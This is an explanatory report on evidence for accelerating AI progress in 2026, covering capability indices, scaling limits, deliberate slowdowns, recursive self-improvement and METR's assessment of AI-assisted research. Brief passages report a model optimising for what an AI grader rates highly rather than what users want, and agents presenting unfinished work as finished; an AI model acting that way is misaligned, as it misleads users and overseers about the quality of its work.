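A similar scare came in the spring, when Anthropic's own version of the ECI showed about six months of progress in two with the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered four possible explanations: a fluke, an increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat, models learning general skills for long tasks, and AI beginning to speed up research. He thought a fluke or a one-off increase in compute most likely, partly because Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large.

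Todd proposed watching whether the next one or two big releases would also beat the trend on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 beat it only slightly. Outside estimates put Mythos close to the trend, so whatever Anthropic's internal tests detected did not lead to faster progress across the field.

November's jump is harder to dismiss because two companies made it within days of each other. Larger models don't clearly explain it. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, but that model was close to the trend when it first appeared, and the jump came with its successor. Help from AI is a more plausible explanation than it was in the spring, when Todd thought it made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR now estimates the acceleration of AI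 research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Later releases should help distinguish these explanations. By May 2027, six months after Fable 5.2, the September line will be at about 175. If the November models only brought forward gains that were coming anyway, the record will hardly have moved by then. If they added a one-off gain to an unchanged pace, the record will be near 181, and if the pace since June continues, it will be near 188. Until then, a temporary jump fits the evidence at least as well as a new trend, and two scores from the same month are too few to justify replacing a rate that held for almost two years.

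### Does a point always mean the same amount of progress?

Progress can be called faster or slower only if each step on the scale used to measure it represents the same amount of improvement. The Celsius scale has this property, since a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as one from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability does. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at the subject, but it would be silly to call that pupil 50% better. Test scores can rank people or models without showing how far apart their abilities are.

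In the ECI, the distances between models depend on the choice of curve. On a logistic curve, raising a score from 80% to 90% takes twice as much extra ability as raising it from 50% to 60%, while on a straight line both gains take the same amount. Epoch tried a straight line with cut-off ends and found that it fitted the benchmark data as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 and 0.864, respectively). Lewis concedes that switching curves would change details more than the overall picture. He is more troubled by the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, because without it the data can only rank the models. An early version of the index made the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 perhaps twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive.

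Time horizons use a real unit, the hour, but Lewis doesn't think hours measure ability either. The horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress combined. Plotting the logarithm of the horizon avoids this implausible result and turns METR's steep curve into something close to the ECI's straight line. Lewis thinks the two charts show the same trend on different vertical scales.

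Lewis also suggests that the 2024 break could be an artefact of the benchmarks. Researchers design benchmarks to tell current models apart, and around the time reasoning models appeared they produced many new tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's tasks similarly change from very short software actions to longer projects, and the best models reached the longer ones at about the time progress seemed to speed up. The ECI and time horizons might therefore agree because they share a flaw. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark without such a change, showed no break. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer benchmarks would look just as steep if Epoch's method had correctly allowed for their steepness.

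The order of the models' scores is enough to test part of the argument. OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in December 2024 and the non-reasoning GPT-4.5 ten weeks later. In Epoch's data, o1 scored 142.7 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, and their 90% ranges don't overlap. Stretching the scale can't reverse that order, so the one-off jump doesn't depend on equal units, although a mix of benchmarks with less mathematics and coding might shrink it. The faster pace after the jump is more vulnerable to Lewis's objection, because measuring pace depends on the distances between scores.

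The best reply to Lewis is that several measures sped up together, and that some of them have units with a natural meaning. The ECI, the mathematics index and time horizons all rely on similar kinds of task, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The price of a fixed level of performance is a more independent measure, because tracking it requires only a judgement that two models perform equally well. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this price is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. That is strong evidence of rapid progress, but it doesn't show that the best models are improving faster than before.

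Lewis considers money the least bad measure, and revenue did accelerate. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company's growth rate changes. Revenue also depends on how quickly customers adopt AI and how many chips are available to serve them.

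Forecasting does not require all that Lewis demands, because a trend can predict next year's score even on a scale with unequal steps. The trend must keep predicting new models' scores correctly, which Epoch checks by testing it on later models. Lewis's objection is a more serious problem for interpreting the scores. Even if the ECI rises by 14 points a year until the end of 2029, to around 212, nobody knows whether a model with that score could do the full range of intellectual work.

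## What drives the speed and how long it can last

The ECI will keep rising by 14 points a year only if companies keep adding training compute, data, reinforcement learning, better algorithms, and longer thinking when someone uses the model. Most of these inputs have to multiply every year to keep ability rising steadily, so a shortage of chips, electricity, money or text will eventually limit each one.

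### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

In pretraining, the initial training on text, a model's loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of one). The higher the probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next, the lower its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and fitted this formula to the results:

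L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a model ten times larger that learns from ten times as much text needs 100 times the compute:

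| Compute | Model size (N) | Tokens (D) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 |
| 1,000,000 | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.722 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and 1.69, so the first increase lowers the loss by 0.12, the second by 0.06 and the third by 0.03.

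Small reductions in loss can nevertheless bring large gains in ability. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's main test text and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason step by step. Models below 0.8 have shown what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI uses a different text from Hoffmann's, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table. Nobody could have predicted those abilities from the loss, which is one reason forecasters also rely on benchmarks.

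### Training compute

More training compute allows a larger model, more data or both. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a hundredfold increase takes just under three years. Most of this growth comes from spending on training, which rises 3.5-fold a year. The rest comes from AI chips, which provide about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar each year.

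Companies can't multiply their spending like this for long. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic kept that up, it would be spending $1 trillion a year by around the end of 2028. All companies' combined capital spending on AI was only approaching that figure in 2026.

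The supply of chips points to a similar date. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much more slowly than training compute. The leading companies have made up the difference by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which was possible because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. Their spending figures imply that their computing power is growing roughly twice as fast as the world's. At that rate, their share would rise from about 25% in 2025 to 100% in 2027 or 2028. Since other companies want chips too, their growth will have to slow before then, unless chip production speeds up a great deal.

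Part of the spending goes on longer training runs. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute to longer runs and expects them to last a full year by around 2029, with a range of 2026 to 2036. Rather than train for more than a year, a company would probably do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods.

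Electricity and building sites are a more local problem. The largest data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million US homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. Data centres also face local opposition over electricity bills, water and air pollution. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, November 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states on 3 November. A company that loses a vote can build elsewhere, so these defeats are more likely to raise costs and cause delays than to cap the world's computing power. The effect would be larger if whole states also rejected data centres.

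### Better algorithms

With better algorithms, a company can reach the same ability with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, although their data allow anything from 1.8 to 5.3 times. Effective compute combines this gain with the growth in hardware:

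growth in effective compute = growth in training compute × algorithmic gain = 5 × 2.8 = 14 times a year

A company using last year's algorithms would need 14 times as many calculations as last year to match this year's best model.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how a chip shortage would affect progress. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, effective compute would still grow sevenfold. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as the straight line of the ECI suggests, progress would slow by about a quarter, to some 10 points a year. The slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need chips to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as compute growth. Help from AI with the research could make it smaller.

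### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that reinforcement learning gave a large boost mainly because companies had spent so little on it before. He thinks they have already used up their cheapest source of progress.

He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rise with compute. Letting the finished model think for longer, using about 100 times the compute, raised its score from roughly 20% to 80%. The same increase in compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is half the slope on a logarithmic scale, so going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 fits this estimate, as the score rose from about 26% to 88% when compute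 increased ten-thousandfold.

Ord attributes the poor return to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per calculation.

This hardly mattered when reinforcement learning was about 1% of the bill. The arithmetic changes once it costs as much as pretraining, as this table shows with the cost of pretraining set at 1:

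| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Rise in total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025. Ord thought the other leading companies were close behind. He thought one more tenfold increase was possible, and perhaps another jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, but then expected "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

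The slopes come from one company's results in mathematics, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. The slopes also describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, which researchers can improve. But the point about cost doesn't depend on the exact slope, because a company can absorb a hundredfold increase in a small expense but not in its largest one.

Longer thinking gives a better return, but the company pays for it again every time someone uses the model. Ord found that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from using much longer chains of reasoning well, about 30 times longer in one example. Thinking for longer can make a model expensive to run, as with Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $26.54 per task. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that pace, it would take three years to give every task 100 times as much thinking,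 even if AI use didn't grow. Demand is growing much faster than supply, so a company that lets its models think for longer has less capacity for new customers.

### The slowdown that did not come in 2026

The LessWrong post that forecast slower growth in time horizons from 2026 or 2027 relied on the same reasoning. By its calculation, even with that slowdown, two fast years would leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied. The AI Futures Project drew the opposite conclusion from the early results, and in April its forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because new models had kept to the faster trend.

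November's doubling time of about 3.6 months is closer to their estimates. The LessWrong forecast covers another year, but the trend would now have to change sharply for it to come true.

Ord's argument has a different weakness. He assumed that progress in pretraining had stalled, so further gains had to come from reinforcement learning and longer thinking. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, which fits Ord's assumption. Since February it has fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

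The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems after the company upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, and that it expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

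The test text is all code, which may account for part of the acceleration. A company that trained on more code would lower this loss without improving its models as much elsewhere. Nine months is also a short period. But the choice of test text can't explain the new mathematical results or November's high ECI scores, which came in the same year. Ord's calculations about reinforcement learning still look sound, but his broader worry that companies may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence looks mistaken.

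### Data

Pretraining also needs text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Longterm Wiki cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which companies would exhaust between 2026 and 2032. Under Hoffmann's recipe, training data grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year when compute grows fivefold. At that rate, a company that started with 14 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in just under four years.

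Larger models could still learn more from the same text, up to a point. With D fixed at 300 trillion, Hoffmann's formula gives a loss of at least 1.726 however large the model becomes, only slightly below the 1.752 in the table's third row. The formula is unreliable here because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to far smaller models, and better algorithms can change its constants.

Companies can supplement their training data with synthetic data, which is text that models write. This works best on tasks where software can check the answers and discard the mistakes, leaving a practically unlimited supply of correct examples. Without such a filter, errors build up. Shumailov and colleagues found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that models trained indiscriminately on the output of earlier models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data.

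Practice environments, another substitute for human text, are simulated offices, websites or software projects in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results through reinforcement learning. They can teach skills that people rarely write down, such as recovering from a mistake halfway through a long job. But someone must build each environment and decide what counts as success, and each attempt teaches the model little for the compute it uses, as Ord describes. A shortage of human text will therefore probably matter least in mathematics and programming and most in work that is hard to check.

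### Deliberate slowing

Companies can also choose to go more slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that taking an extra year or two to reach critical levels of AI ability could greatly reduce the risks. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and its alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions). WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

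Delaying one Anthropic training run by six weeks delays AI progress by far less, because the company's other research continues in the meantime and the postponed run can start with better algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he considers slightly too low.

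Outsiders also have to take the delay largely on trust. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. But it finds some support for the claim in the company's share-offering documents from October, which had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in those documents would carry legal risk.

Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop better ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, and the 14-day wait by about four weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence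 by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They explain that the delays would not be longer because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Their results only weakly confirm Lifland's because they used the AI Futures Project's own model.

Because ability grows with the logarithm of compute, progress takes ever more compute, and limiting compute slows progress less than one might expect. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each step in ability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a company can give up a large share of its compute without falling as far behind as that share suggests. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a company that halved its training compute and then resumed the usual growth would fall only about three months behind. To gain Amodei's extra year this way, it would have to cut its compute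 to a fourteenth of its usual level.

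## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A chip shortage or a deliberate pause would slow AI progress less if AI did more of the research. Better models could then help build still better ones, and progress could accelerate even if the supply of chips didn't grow faster. People often call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), but some mean any feedback from AI to its own development, while others mean AI that develops its successor without human help. Because the term is ambiguous, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham ask how strong the feedback is and whether it could keep progress accelerating by itself in their July 2026 note for METR on the economics of RSI.

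### A model of the feedback loop

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), the paper behind the note, starts with algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubles, a company needs half as much compute to train a model of the same ability. Researchers keep raising efficiency, but improvements usually become harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

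AI could supply that extra research. Higher efficiency leads to a more capable model, which does more research, which raises efficiency again. Whether this outweighs the growing difficulty depends on the strength of each step:

r × u × k > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, AI agents and experiments. The variable u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI, so 0.1 means about 10%. The variable k is the number of ECI points a company gains when its algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), a constant that keeps the formula simple.

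If the product is above one, progress keeps accelerating even if the company adds no researchers or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is below one, progress slows unless the company keeps adding both.

The paper estimates r at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It puts k at about 6.5, so a tripling of efficiency adds about seven ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort, which requires a u of about 0.15.

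The actual value seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain works out to only 9% per point, compounded.

The table applies the model to a company that triples its algorithmic efficiency with the same staff and chips. It assumes the rate of discovery is proportional to research effort.

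| Extra research per ECI point | Research effort afterwards | Pace of algorithmic progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 0.3 times as fast |
| 9% | 1.9 times | 0.6 times as fast |
| 17% | 3 times | Unchanged |
| 25% | 4.9 times | 1.6 times as fast |

The break-even row shows 17% because the gains compound, which is the same as 0.15 on the paper's logarithmic scale.

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal while a company keeps growing. At 9% per point, the product r × u × k is about 0.56. In the long run, such a loop would multiply the algorithmic progress that comes from adding people and chips by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3.

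The estimate of r is fragile, though. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 figure for algorithmic progress, but they also list a newer figure, tenfold a year, that covers all stages of training. With that figure, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7% per point, below the 9% they calculate. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. The value of u is also probably rising, since each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than the one before. The calculation is most useful for showing what companies would need to measure.

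### What could weaken the loop

A team with ten times as many ideas still needs chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. More ideas may be worth little without more experiments, and vice versa. Alternatively, AI may be able to make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which is true using data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, but Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

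Better algorithms may also bring little benefit without larger training runs. Past improvements have mostly helped large models, so a method that AI discovers this year might be of little use until the company using it has more chips.

Another problem is that AI may help with only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI improves only one of them. Even if that process became free, the total cost would only halve. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down until AI could help with the other process too. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to an apple-picking robot that mostly reaches the low fruit, because agents have so far mostly made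 the easy improvements.

Revenue, by contrast, could strengthen the loop, because more capable models bring in more money to spend on chips and data, although this takes longer than improving software. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

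The most detailed evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's staff examined internal data there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes much of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and figures for spending on AI agents, and it interviewed about 15 key employees.

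METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the past year's gains would have taken about two years. Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models roughly twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

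Part of this result comes from unreleased models. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times acceleration given in an earlier Anthropic document because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the newer models finished training between July and October. According to thezvi, progress across Anthropic's released models alone could still have looked like the old pace with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. This may be why Epoch's public index showed little sign of faster progress until November.

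METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that share applies to the estimate of 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. This attribution is less certain than the acceleration itself, since there could be causes other than compute and AI. METR believes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps people do research and does little of it alone, although METR saw some signs that this will change soon.

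METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months. It found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. But its view changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, so they must largely trust METR. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He gave a plausible reason in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026): the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

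There are some grounds for trusting METR's assessment. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration". Its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, as thezvi points out.

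Anthropic's acceleration may look larger than it is because its index consists mostly of verifiable tasks, where reinforcement learning works best. METR adds that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later pace look fast. A comparison with OpenAI supports the possibility that some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up. On OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the ixbt.com article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only about 1.2 times the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured across the industry since late 2024.

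Even the lower end of METR's range would be notable. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely growth in effective compute was to triple in speed by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20% from the experts and 8% from the forecasters. A little over a year later, METR could not rule out a threefold acceleration in capabilities at Anthropic. But Anthropic was buying more chips throughout, so its faster progress doesn't show that the feedback loop could sustain itself.

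### Why a person's speed-up is larger than a company's

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls in October, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

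An earlier trial shows how badly people can judge their own speed. In 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers were about 20% slower with AI, according to METR's Thomas Kwa, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. We can't infer much about current models from this result, partly because the developers had little experience with AI tools. By 2026, METR could no longer run such a trial properly because developers were too reluctant to work without AI. It surveyed technical workers instead, and they reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That probably means AI now helps, but the new evidence is self-reported rather than measured in a controlled trial, and the developers' self-reports in 2025 were wrong.

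Output offers another way to estimate the gain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa used this figure to calculate how much more research each person was doing. In his simplest case, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

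Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If this was half, and AI did not speed up the rest of their work, such as thinking, planning and interpreting results, then eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much research (8^0.5).

Kwa then checked what happens if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If substitution is harder, researchers might have become 23 times faster at coding and cut it to 17% of their time. If it is easier, they might have become only 4.2 times faster and spent 95% of their time on it. Either case would produce eight times as much code, and the gain in research would be 2.75 times in the first and 3.07 times in the second.

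The quality of the code matters more. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for a task when they used AI. If the same applies at Anthropic, the eightfold rise amounts to about 4.4-fold, and in Kwa's more detailed model the gain is close to twofold. People also use AI to write programs that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand and that add little to the research. Kwa's best guess is a gain of about 2.5 times from AI coding alone, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

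A faster researcher still has to share the company's chips. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

company speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

Holding compute fixed makes the second term 1, which isolates the effect of faster researchers. If each researcher is 2.83 times as productive, the company's research is 1.77 times as fast. If employees really were 12 times as productive, it would be 3.9 times as fast, which is above METR's whole range. METR's estimate of 1.9 times would mean each person is about 3.2 times as productive, or 2.7 times if AI is responsible for only 80% of the extra speed. Both figures are far closer to Kwa's estimate than to the staff polls. But the exponents are one researcher's judgement, and if chips matter less than Greenblatt supposes, the company would gain more.

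### What AI agents do at OpenAI

OpenAI measures its agents on tasks that its researchers actually give them. Between March and October, the share that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and, as OpenAI reported in November, from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varies greatly with the kind of work:

| Research task | Agents' success rate |
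|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

This unevenness could weaken the loop. As agents take over the easier tasks, the remaining ones fill more of the researchers' time and increasingly determine the project's speed. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The figures leave out the work that researchers never hand over, so they do not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research.

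Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. Each day in October, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher, 11 times as much as in May, but research has not become 11 times as fast. In its September report, OpenAI said that agents were meaningfully accelerating its research but that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures. More activity can also mean more checking. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that people sometimes have to make major corrections to work that an agent has presented as finished.

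An OpenAI survey of 101 research staff gives a better indication of the agents' value. It asked what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make the company's research about 1.3 times as fast. The question was hypothetical, and people may hesitate to trade away colleagues. But deciding what to give up probably encourages more careful thought than guessing a multiple in a poll, and the resulting figure was much lower.

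Most of the important ideas still come from people. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September. Pretraining staff said they had developed some ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. They also thought they were better than AI at judging which ideas are worth testing, though one pretraining researcher had no confidence that this advantage would last.

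How long it lasts will largely determine how strong the loop becomes. OpenAI says it already has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's internal data, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and research to be almost fully automated by the end of that year. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even full automation would not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. Progress could still slow down at a company with no human researchers if each improvement makes the next much harder to find, or if experiments have to wait for chips.

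## From test scores to ordinary work

AI companies are unusually well suited to using AI because much of their research consists of code, which software can test, and their staff know the models well. Few architects, video editors or shop managers have either advantage, so evidence about their work has to come mostly from tests in which people judge the results. On one such test, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects in October 2025. By November 2026, the best result was 41.3%.

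### Why a model can pass a test and fail at a job

Unlike most test questions, a manager's request often leaves unclear what counts as a good answer. thezvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted. It is better at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted at all. When OpenAI released the model, Altman conceded that the company had more to do to make its new models nice to work with.

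Tests also tend to supply all the information a model needs, whereas much of what an employee needs to know exists only in colleagues' heads. A model without access to a company's history starts every task with as little of this knowledge as a new employee. Lacking it hinders people too, as METR found when it hired contractors to repair its software.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, defines AGI fairly modestly in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets this standard. But he points out that it leaves out dealing with people, as well as most actual jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

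Mistakes matter more when they are hard to spot. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* gives the example of engineering calculations that look fine, though the building will collapse in the first storm. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hidden flaw in a hospital tool for predicting sepsis. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting that doctors had recognised the illness.

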